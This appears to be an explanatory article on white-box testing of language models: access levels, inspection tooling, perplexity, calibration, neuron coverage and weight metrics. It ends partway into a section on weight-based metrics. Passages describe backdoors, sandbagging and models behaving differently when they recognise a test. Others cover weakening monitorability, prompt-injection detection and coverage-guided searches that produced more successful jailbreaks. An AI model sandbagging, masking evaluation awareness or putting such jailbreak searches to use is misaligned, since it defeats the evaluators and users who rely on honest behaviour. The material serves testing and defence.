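# White-box testing of AI models by downstream developers: metrics, pruning and inspection of internals

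## What access to a model's internals means and who has it

White-box testing of an AI model means examining or changing the numbers inside it, rather than only reading its answers. The term comes from software testing, where a tester who has the source code can check parts of a program that users never see. Training stores an AI model's behaviour in billions or trillions of numbers rather than in code, and anyone who downloads those numbers can measure them, alter them and see how the output changes.

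A downstream developer is a person or organisation that adapts or builds on a model someone else trained. Downstream developers mostly want to know whether the model will behave acceptably in a particular product. Behavioural testing, also called black-box testing, examines this through the model's outputs for chosen inputs. White-box tests add evidence from the model's internals, though they do not always beat prompting in direct comparisons.

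### From prompt to answer

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention block and an MLP block.

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. For every token it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and the comparison yields attention scores, which set how much of each earlier value flows to the current position. One attention head, of which a layer has many, computes

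softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns a row of numbers into positive ones that sum to one. In "The bank raised its rates", a head can carry information from "bank" to "its".

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it longer, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Researchers usually call the values in the longer vector the language model's neurons. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received. This running sum, called the residual stream, carries the output of early layers to later ones.

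After the last layer the model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A user sees only the chosen tokens. If the software always picks the most likely token, a model that assigns a probability of 0.51 to refusing a request looks the same to the user as one that assigns 0.99. But a developer who can read the probabilities can tell them apart.

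A model's weights, also called parameters, are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the values the model computes at each layer for a particular input. A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity, such as the loss (the model's prediction error), changes when a weight or activation changes slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. A tester can use gradients to find which weights, or which words in a prompt, most affect an answer.

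Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, show what access to internals makes possible with a small experiment that could not be run by sending prompts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer's MLP block to 10 at the last token. This reversed the meaning of the continuation, and the model wrote a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

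### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), presents the standard argument for inspecting a model's internals. They wrote about outside auditors of commercial models, who at that time mostly had what they call black-box access, which allows an auditor to send queries and read replies. Grey-box access adds limited access to internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data. They argue that white-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, study the mechanism behind a failure, and bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use.

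Casper and colleagues add two categories that matter for downstream developers. "De facto white-box" access lets a tester run any process on a model but not copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the model was developed, such as its training data, code, documentation and the maker's own test results. A developer using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, often has full access to the model's internals but very little of this surrounding information.

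Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, turn these distinctions into a scheme for outside evaluators. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, then combine the three into levels:

- AL1 gives black-box access and minimal information. It includes versions of the model without safety training and, where the model writes out its reasoning, the raw reasoning text.
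- AL2 gives grey-box access and substantial information. Evaluators can see log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities), choose how the software samples tokens, and fine-tune on their own data.
- AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information. Evaluators can read and change activations, use gradients, and fine-tune with a loss function of their own design.

AL1 and AL2 come with at least 20 business days of testing, and AL3 with more. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This is their own reading of the code, which they describe as open to interpretation.

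The two schemes classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues place it with white-box methods, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, because a company can offer it as a service without handing over weights. Charnock and colleagues also define reading activations as grey-box but leave it out of their list for AL2, so an evaluator would in effect need AL3 to do it. In practice, it is clearer to ask what each test has to read or change.

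| Family of tests | What the tester reads or changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Prompts and answers | Black-box |
| Perplexity and related metrics (how well the model predicts a text) | Probabilities of the text's tokens | Grey-box |
| Neuron coverage (the share of neurons a test set activates) | Activations, read only | Grey-box if the provider exposes activations, otherwise white-box |
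| Metrics computed from weights | Weights, read only | White-box |
| Pruning and quantisation for deployment (removing weights, or storing them less precisely) | Weights, rewritten | White-box |
| Pruning to find what a behaviour depends on | Weights, rewritten, often with activations or gradients as a guide | White-box |
| Probes (small classifiers that read a property from activations) | Activations, read only | Grey-box if the provider exposes activations, otherwise white-box |
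| Translation of activations into words or features | Activations, and for some methods weights | Mostly white-box |
| Ablation and steering (disabling a component, or pushing activations in a chosen direction) | Activations, changed while the model runs | White-box |
| Further training as a test | Weights, updated by training | Grey-box through a fine-tuning service, white-box for full control |
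| Comparison of two versions of a model | Both sets of weights | White-box |

### Who has what

The company that trains a closed model has all of this for its own use. Its customers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which passes prompts to the company's servers and returns text. At most, customers also get some token probabilities and a restricted form of fine-tuning. Companies have reasons to limit even the probabilities because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, an outsider can use them to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the length of its internal vectors. Official evaluators get only somewhat better access. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, and two of the evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week with it.

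A developer who downloads an open-weight model has all its weights, can read and alter any activation, and can keep the file permanently. Recent examples include Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral, and Amazon's Ergo. Keeping the file allows the developer to repeat a test later, which nobody can do with a closed model once its provider withdraws it.

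The download usually does not include the training data. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reserve "open source" for models that also come with code, documented training data and a permissive licence, and they observe that many open models do not meet this definition. Without the data, a developer cannot check what the model's makers filtered out, or whether the training text included questions from a public benchmark, which would inflate the model's score.

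Miller and colleagues also give the best available picture of what weights are good for. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight open model families and found 258 that needed the weights; for comparison they examined 137 papers that used closed models. They sorted the work into eight uses:

- Five need weights: continued pretraining, compression, combining models, modifying them, and measuring how they run on hardware.
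- Fine-tuning and the examination of internals mostly need weights, because closed APIs offer only narrow versions of both.
- Prompting needs no weights, and it was almost the only thing researchers did with closed models.

The sample leans towards well-cited papers on popular models, so it is better evidence of which uses exist than of how common they are. It also covers research papers, not products. Still, nearly every white-box row in the table above falls under compression, examination or fine-tuning, and developers using a closed API can do little of this.

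### Software and cost

Developers who have a model's weights also need tools to test its internals, because ordinary software for running a model returns text and discards the activations. These tools pause the computation at a chosen point, copy or replace a value, and then resume it.

NNsight, the tool behind the "truth" and "lie" example, does this for models written in PyTorch, the most common programming library for neural networks. A researcher writes a few lines of code naming the values to read and the changes to make. NNsight stores these as an "intervention graph", a description of the experiment that is separate from the model, and can send the graph to another computer. Its companion service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared machines. It runs many users' graphs on the same copy of a model without one user's changes affecting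 another's results, and returns only the values each user asked to save. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, using NDIF was faster than loading a model on one's own machine for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. This remote access comes close to what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Companies could in principle offer their closed models the same way, but NDIF itself has no access to those models.

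Products need different tools, because their models run on inference engines built to serve many users quickly, such as the popular open-source engine vLLM. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on from IBM that gives access to internals while vLLM is serving. It can save chosen activations without affecting the answer ("passive programming") or change the activations ("active programming"). One use is detecting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model has to process. The add-on records selected attention heads and measures how much of their attention falls on the developer's own instructions. A low score suggests an attack. The sample settings for one 8-billion-parameter IBM model list 41 heads to monitor.

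Finding those 41 heads is the hard part, and the developer has to do it before vLLM Hook can measure them. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes an imaginary bank whose assistant recommends a rival's product 1% of the time. In this example, vLLM Hook diagnoses exactly which connections cause the error and then fixes it. Ko and colleagues claim less for the tool. They put the search for the important internal states in a separate "build" step, which the developer carries out beforehand, and they call that step beyond the project's current scope.

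Speed is another obstacle. Fast engines record the whole sequence of operations on the graphics processor (GPU) and replay it without involving the main processor, and they compute attention without ever writing the attention scores to main memory. Reading internals the simple way prevents both optimizations. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, measured the slowdown on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering a single layer raised the delay between tokens by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens, another research library. Their own system, OrigaMI, builds the intervention into the recorded sequence and raised the delay by only 1.2%. Ko and colleagues take a similar approach in the current version of vLLM Hook and also report a small overhead. The slower tools are good enough for a test that runs overnight, but not for a check on every customer request.

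Access to a model's internals can also slightly change the computation being tested. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that most points where software can capture a value leave a small Qwen model's output bit-for-bit identical. At some points, capturing the value stops the compiler from merging neighbouring operations, which slightly changes the rounding.

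The largest obstacle is the model's size. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Each layer of such a "mixture-of-experts" model has many alternative MLP blocks, and each token passes through a few of them. This saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need different blocks. The Chinese technology writer 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit precision and 1.4 terabytes in 4-bit. On GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the weights would fill 70 GPUs at 16 bits or need 18 at 4 bits, before counting activations. Tests that need a gradient for every weight would take another 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page gives a one-line command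 for serving the model with vLLM, which works for anyone who has the necessary hardware.

Some tests need memory beyond what the model itself uses. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Blum and colleagues attached five of them to a 70-billion-parameter model, which took up an extra 11.5 gigabytes of memory on each of the model's four GPUs.

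Most developers therefore work with smaller models, and so do most researchers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. The survey is from 2024 and models have changed since, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying white-box results to a model hundreds of times larger.

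### Why outputs can mislead

Developers inspect a model's internals mainly because behavioural tests are unreliable. The most basic weakness of these tests is that they cover very few of the possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. If a developer tries 3,000 prompts and sees no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but a product with a million requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. That bound also holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, and attackers choose theirs differently. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). They also argue that the choice of prompts biases the result, and that a model's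 maker who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw.

More prompts would help with sampling, but much less with sandbagging, which means performing below true ability in an evaluation. A model that can do a task can give the same wrong answer as one that cannot. Charnock and colleagues suggest fine-tuning, which can draw out an ability that prompting misses, and probes on activations, which may pick up signs of deliberate underperformance. To test such methods, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as failing a test they could pass. Because the flaw is known, researchers can score a method clearly on whether it finds it. It is unclear whether a flaw put in on purpose is as hard to find as one that arose by accident.

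Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It can make even a large, well-designed behavioural test unreliable, because a model that behaves well when tested may not do so in use. When two of Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, said it could not rule out that evaluation awareness had changed their behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, expects evaluation awareness to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports, from pre-release testing, that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

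*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a white-box measurement of whether a model that recognises a test acts on that recognition. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal readouts tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that neither figure shows whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Outside developers cannot run this measurement on either Claude model, because both are closed, but they can run it on an open-weight model.

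## Metrics computed from a model's probabilities, neurons and weights

The simplest white-box tests compute a number without changing the model. Perplexity and related metrics are computed from texts run through the model, and describe how it spreads its probabilities over possible tokens. Neuron coverage evaluates the tests themselves by measuring how much of the model they exercise. A few other metrics use only the weights and need no test data.

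Almost all of these metrics give values that are specific to one model. Perplexity depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and neuron coverage depends on a threshold that must suit the model's range of activations. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold of 0.1 for one model and 50 for another. So these metrics work best for comparing two versions of one model, or two test sets on the same model.

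### Perplexity and KL divergence

The negative log-likelihood of a token to which the model gives probability p is −ln p, which is zero if the model was certain of the token and grows as the token becomes less likely. Perplexity is the exponential of the average over all N tokens of a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ )

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their negative log-likelihoods are ln 2, 2 ln 2 and 3 ln 2. The average is 2 ln 2, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

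Now suppose a second model's tokeniser splits the same text into six tokens, and this model gives the whole text the same probability, 1/64. Its perplexity is 2, which looks much better, although both models predict the text equally well. Dividing the total number of bits by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens removes this distortion. If the text has 12 characters, both models need 6 bits for it, or half a bit per character. Other differences remain. For example, a chat model can have a worse perplexity on web pages than the base model it came from, because its makers trained it to write answers rather than web pages.

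Perplexity can also be used to flag oddly worded prompts, and it takes little compute. Zhou and colleagues tested a filter that flags a prompt if its perplexity is higher than that of every plainly worded malicious question in a reference set. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older chat model from Meta, the filter passed 98.7% of ordinary prompts and caught 81.5% of attacks that append a near-gibberish suffix found by a gradient-based algorithm. But it caught only 9.4% of the jailbreaks in a large mixed collection, and none from two methods that wrap the request in fluent text, which tends to have low perplexity.

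When a developer has two versions of a model with the same vocabulary, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives a more complete comparison. If the original model assigns probabilities pᵢ to the possible next tokens and the modified one assigns qᵢ, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose there are three possible tokens, to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the modified model gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0, or about 0.097. Perplexity can miss such a change after compression. If the next token in the test text is the third, both models give it 0.1, so the perplexity is the same.

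The developer averages the divergence over many positions in many texts. This average measures how much the model has changed, but not whether it has become worse, since repairing a fault also raises the divergence. The average also depends on the choice of texts, so a modification that affects only the model's refusals will hardly show up in an average over encyclopedia articles. The calculation needs the probabilities of all tokens, which closed APIs rarely provide.

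### Likelihood scoring, calibration and entropy

For many multiple-choice benchmarks, the tester appends each candidate answer to the question, adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and counts the candidate with the highest total as the model's choice. The model doesn't generate any text, so there is no random sampling and no free text to parse. The method works on base models that don't follow instructions, and the gap between the top two totals shows how close the model was to a different choice.

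A weakness of likelihood scoring is that the tester has to decide how to treat length. Suppose one candidate is a single token with probability 0.3, and another has three tokens with probability 0.6 each. The first scores higher on total probability (0.3 against 0.216), but the second scores higher on the average per token, and neither rule is obviously right. Likelihood scores can also differ from the model's written answers. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that instruction-tuned models often gave the highest first-token probability to one option letter but chose a different option when they wrote out their answer. For a product that shows users written text, a likelihood score is therefore only indirect evidence.

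Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its answers, matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, developers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and the other 40 have 0.6. If 48 of the first group (80%) and 24 of the second (60%) are correct, the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

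A model's confidence can be well calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. Calibration can also change with further training. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam and that post-training made its calibration considerably worse. A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore measure calibration again, on questions from the product, rather than rely on a figure for the base model.

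Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, whichever token it ends up choosing:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give an entropy of 1.5 bits, and certainty gives zero. High entropy is a plausible sign that an answer is a guess, but a model may also be uncertain only about the wording, for example between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which begin with different tokens but mean the same thing.

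In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to predict when a language model's answers were wrong. They sampled several answers to the same question, used a language model to group answers with the same meaning, and computed the entropy over the groups. If all ten samples give Paris as the answer, in whatever wording, the semantic entropy is zero. This predicted wrong answers better than ordinary entropy did. It detects answers that the model makes up differently each time but misses errors that the model repeats consistently. One version only counts the samples in each group, so a developer can apply it to a closed model without seeing any probabilities.

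### Neuron coverage

In ordinary software testing, code coverage is the share of a program's statements that a set of tests executes. Tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run, so low coverage is a good reason to write more of them. In 2017, *DeepXplore*, by Pei, Cao and colleagues, applied the idea to neural networks. Code coverage is useless for these networks because every input runs the same code. For most of the systems tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

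They counted a neuron as covered if at least one test pushed its output above a threshold t. Later criteria use other rules, and Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general formula that includes most of them:

coverage(f, D) = Σᵤ φ(f(u, D)) / |U|

Here U is a set of units, each a single neuron or a group of neurons, and f(u, D) denotes the values that unit u takes when network f processes the test suite D. The rule φ turns those values into a score. In DeepXplore, each unit is one neuron, and φ is 1 if the neuron's highest value exceeds t and 0 otherwise.

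Consider a toy network with four neurons and a suite of three tests:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Test B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Test C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, test A covers neuron 1 and test B covers neuron 2, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. Test C covers no additional neurons. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 adds neuron 4 and raises coverage to 75%, although the network and tests are unchanged. Neuron 3 is uncovered at both thresholds, so a tester following the method would look for an input that activates it.

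DeepXplore finds such inputs with gradients. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an image x that all of them put in the same class c, then changes the image step by step to increase

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x)

The first two terms keep the other networks' probability for class c high while lowering network j's, and the last raises the output of a neuron n that no test has yet activated. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. If the networks then disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image. In one case, a self-driving network correctly steered left on a road image but turned right into the guard rail on a slightly darker version. Pei and colleagues found thousands of such errors in 15 networks for images, driving and malware detection.

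It is unclear how much coverage contributed to this, because the search also looked for disagreement directly. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argues that the errors reported for high-coverage test suites more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs than from the coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines coverage more directly, by generating test suites specifically to raise it. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2020 paper as finding that raising coverage could produce less natural inputs, and that coverage could even correlate negatively with finding faults.

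### A criterion for whole layers

Part of the trouble may be that neuron coverage treats neurons like lines of code. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, point out that a line of code either runs or does not, whereas a neuron below the threshold can still affect the output. The outputs of neurons in a layer also tend to rise and fall together, so counting neurons one at a time ignores much of what the layer does. They therefore proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures each layer as a whole and uses no threshold.

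NLC starts from the covariance of each pair of neurons, which measures how far their outputs vary together across the test suite. For a layer l with m neurons, it adds up the absolute values of all the covariances, including each neuron's variance, and divides by the number of pairs:

NLCₗ = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

A network's NLC score is the sum of its layers' scores. A test suite whose inputs produce widely varying activations gets a high score. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC tracked the diversity of a test suite better than earlier criteria, and that searches guided by it found more errors and more varied ones.

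Kim and colleagues object that NLC is not a coverage measure in the usual sense, because adding tests can lower it. For example, if two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with values of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger suite still contains the original tests and may have gained useful borderline cases. Yuan and colleagues ignore any test that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The score rises from 25 to 62.5 if the ±5 tests come first, but stays at 100 if the ±10 tests do.

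The order of the test images affects NLC scores in practice. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times and computed NLC for three image classifiers. On the larger dataset, ImageNet, the lowest score was between 7.5% and 10.4% below the highest, depending on the classifier. They also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every case, so the score mostly described that layer, although NLC is meant to describe all of them. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer who gets a score of 3,000 cannot tell whether to stop testing.

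Kim and colleagues' criticism of the evidence for NLC also matters for later studies. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a test set of 10,000 real images must be more diverse than an equally large set made by adding noise to 100 of them, and judged each criterion by whether it ranked the real set higher. Kim and colleagues compared the activations that such sets produce and found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images kept most of the original set's diversity by that measure. The assumed ranking may match how diverse the images look to a person, but it may still be a poor standard for judging a metric based on activations.

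### Neuron coverage in language models

Nearly all of this work was on image classifiers. Ren and colleagues provide the most thorough test on transformer language models. They used six models. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT process text but do not generate it, GPT-2 and Llama generate text from left to right, and T5 has separate parts for processing input and generating output. Most of the detailed results are for BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The tasks were translation, summarisation and four kinds of classification (news topics, sentiment, whether two questions are equivalent, and whether one sentence follows from another).

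For transformers, the study defined neurons as the outputs of each attention head and of the whole attention block, plus the inner and final values of the MLP block. It excluded queries, keys and values. Each neuron's activation was averaged over all the tokens of an input. The study used seven criteria from the literature that were practical to compute on large models. Several of these compare a neuron's activation with the lowest and highest values it reaches on training data.

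| Criterion | What counts towards coverage | Diversity: cases in the expected order | Class balance: cases in the expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (NC) | Neurons that exceed a threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| K-multisection (KMNC) | Sections of each neuron's usual range that some test reaches, with 10, 50 or 100 sections | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Neuron boundary (NBC) | Activations outside the usual range, at either end | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
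| Strong activation (SNAC) | Activations above the usual range | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| NLC | Covariance within each layer | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| NLC+ | The same, ignoring tests that would lower it | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Causal coverage (CC) | Causal links between neurons that the tests bring out, in three layers | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Counting each threshold or section number separately, there are 11 settings, which on three models makes 33 cases.

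**Errors.** Ren and colleagues mainly asked whether coverage rises when a test suite contains inputs that make the model fail. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a small change that left the model's answer the same, such as "How" becoming "Htow". The other had the same kind of change but made the answer wrong, such as "medicine" becoming "medicwne". If coverage responds to errors, adding the copies that the model got wrong should raise it clearly more than adding the copies it got right.

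Adding the failures raised almost every criterion. On Llama-2, for example, SNAC went from 0.451 to 0.680 with one of the attack methods. But adding harmless noise raised them nearly as much. In left-to-right models, SNAC rose by an average of 0.226 with the failures and 0.218 with the noise. Ren and colleagues put the average difference over all cases at 0.32%, though their results section also gives 0.28%, based on total gains of 2.849 for the failures and 2.757 for the noise. By those totals, the increase from noise was about 97% as large as the increase from the failures.

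The small difference was statistically significant for SNAC and causal coverage in all three types of transformer, but never for NLC or NLC+. Even where it was significant, it was far too small for a developer to tell from it whether new tests had exposed new failures.

**Diversity.** Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original inputs with a set of the same size made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them, and with a larger set made the same way. They expected a good criterion to rank the originals highest and the smaller altered set lowest, which happened in 26 of 33 cases. One of the 26 is doubtful because the printed NLC+ value for T5 is higher for the larger altered set (0.481) than for the originals (0.479). With the translation and summarisation tasks included, the paper reports 44 of 56 cases, although its tables contain only 55.

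Kim and colleagues criticised this kind of ranking, so the 26 cases show agreement with an assumption that may be wrong. The test of class balance has a firmer basis. It compared 2,500 inputs from one class, 5,000 from that class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. The criteria put these in the expected order in 30 of 33 cases. This is useful to a developer who has many unlabelled inputs and can check only some of them, because higher coverage is a reasonable sign that the selection includes more than one kind of input.

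Several of the failures came from saturation. At a threshold of 0.25, BERT's neuron coverage was already 1.000 for the original inputs, so it could not rise further. On Llama-2, coverage was 0.966 at the same threshold but 0.371 at a threshold of 0.75, so a coverage figure is of little use without its threshold.

**Generating tests.** Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a search for failures. They began with 1,000 inputs and generated 10,000 variants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the guided version, a variant that raised coverage went back into the pool for further changes. Unguided changes caused 1,589 misclassifications. Guidance by NC caused 1,604, a difference that could be due to chance, while NBC caused 1,815 and SNAC 1,801. Using all three caused 2,045.

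The results therefore support the 4.56% gain in the paper's abstract, read as percentage points (20.45% against 15.89%), and not the 3.35% in its introduction. This is 29% more failures than the unguided search found. The combined guidance took about 265 seconds for classification and 7,700 seconds, or over two hours, for translation and summarisation. Whether it is worth using depends on what else the developer could do in that time, such as generating more unguided variants.

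Ren and colleagues found similar success rates in models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters, but some criteria may be impractical to compute on much larger models. NLC needs a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer. A Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters has 11,008 inner MLP neurons per layer, so the covariance matrix for each of its 32 layers has about 121 million entries.

### Ordinary and jailbreak prompts

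Zhou and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about coverage. They ran 1,500 ordinary prompts on four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters, then measured the effect of adding 500 prompts of one of three kinds: paraphrases of the baseline prompts, plainly worded harmful requests, or jailbreaks. In the attention layers, paraphrases raised neuron coverage by an average of 3.2% and jailbreaks by 15.2%. In the MLP layers, jailbreaks raised it by only 3.0%, so the result depends heavily on which layers are measured.

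They then trained a small classifier to detect jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each attention layer. It was right 93.6% of the time on average across three models, far better than the perplexity filter. It also did well on attack methods not in its training data, but was less reliable on new kinds of ordinary question. On one set of these, it wrongly flagged about 18% of the questions for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

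This result differs from that of Ren and colleagues, who found almost no response to errors, but the two studies compare different kinds of input. Ren and colleagues' noisy and erroneous inputs look alike and differ mainly in whether the model gets the answer wrong. The jailbreak prompts differ from the ordinary ones in subject, length and style, and many use elaborate templates. Any of these differences could raise coverage, whether or not the attack succeeds.

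Zhou and colleagues' own figures suggest that prompt style contributes a lot to the increase in coverage. The plainly worded harmful requests raised attention-layer coverage by about 6% on average, much less than the jailbreaks did, although the subject matter was similar. The largest increase from jailbreaks, 24%, was in Pythia, which has had no safety training and so has no refusals for a jailbreak to bypass. Zhou and colleagues note that in such models the cause may be the unusual templates and instructions in the attack prompts.

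Neuron coverage most likely responds to unfamiliar text and only very weakly to failure. A better test would compare jailbreaks that succeed with ones that use the same template and fail. The studies also measured activations differently, which could explain part of the gap. Ren and colleagues averaged over all tokens, while Zhou and colleagues used only the last token of the prompt, where they found the strongest contrast between attacks and paraphrases.

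The detector may be useful to a developer even if it only recognises the style of known attacks, as long as nobody mistakes it for a detector of harmful answers. Coverage can also help find new attacks. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite jailbreak prompts over five rounds, each time continuing from the version that raised coverage most. By the fifth round, 32 prompts were successful, compared with 12 when they chose the next version at random. This was a small trial on one model, but it agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that coverage is more useful for guiding a search than for grading its results.

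The raw values in the two studies also mean little outside their own setting. Ren and colleagues report NLC values of about 0.2 or less for Llama-2, while Zhou and colleagues report about 6 million for the attention layers of the Llama-2 chat model and 333 billion for the MLP layers of one of Google's Gemma models. Another of Zhou and colleagues' criteria counts distinct patterns of top neurons. In the attention layers, this count rose by 33% when they added 33% more prompts, whether paraphrases or jailbreaks, because nearly every prompt counted as a new pattern.

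### Metrics computed from weights alone

Unlike all the metrics so far, metrics based only on the weights don't depend on the choice of test texts. The best-known tool for computing them is WeightWatcher, which Charles Martin developed from research with Michael Mahoney. It is meant to estimate how well a model's makers trained it, without any training or test data.

For each weight matrix W, the method computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which show how strongly W stretches its input in different directions. If the entries of W are random numbers, the eigenvalues stay within a fairly narrow band. Training tends to produce a few much larger ones, and in many well-trained networks the upper part of the distribution roughly follows a power law, with the density of eigenvalues at λ proportional to λ^(−α).

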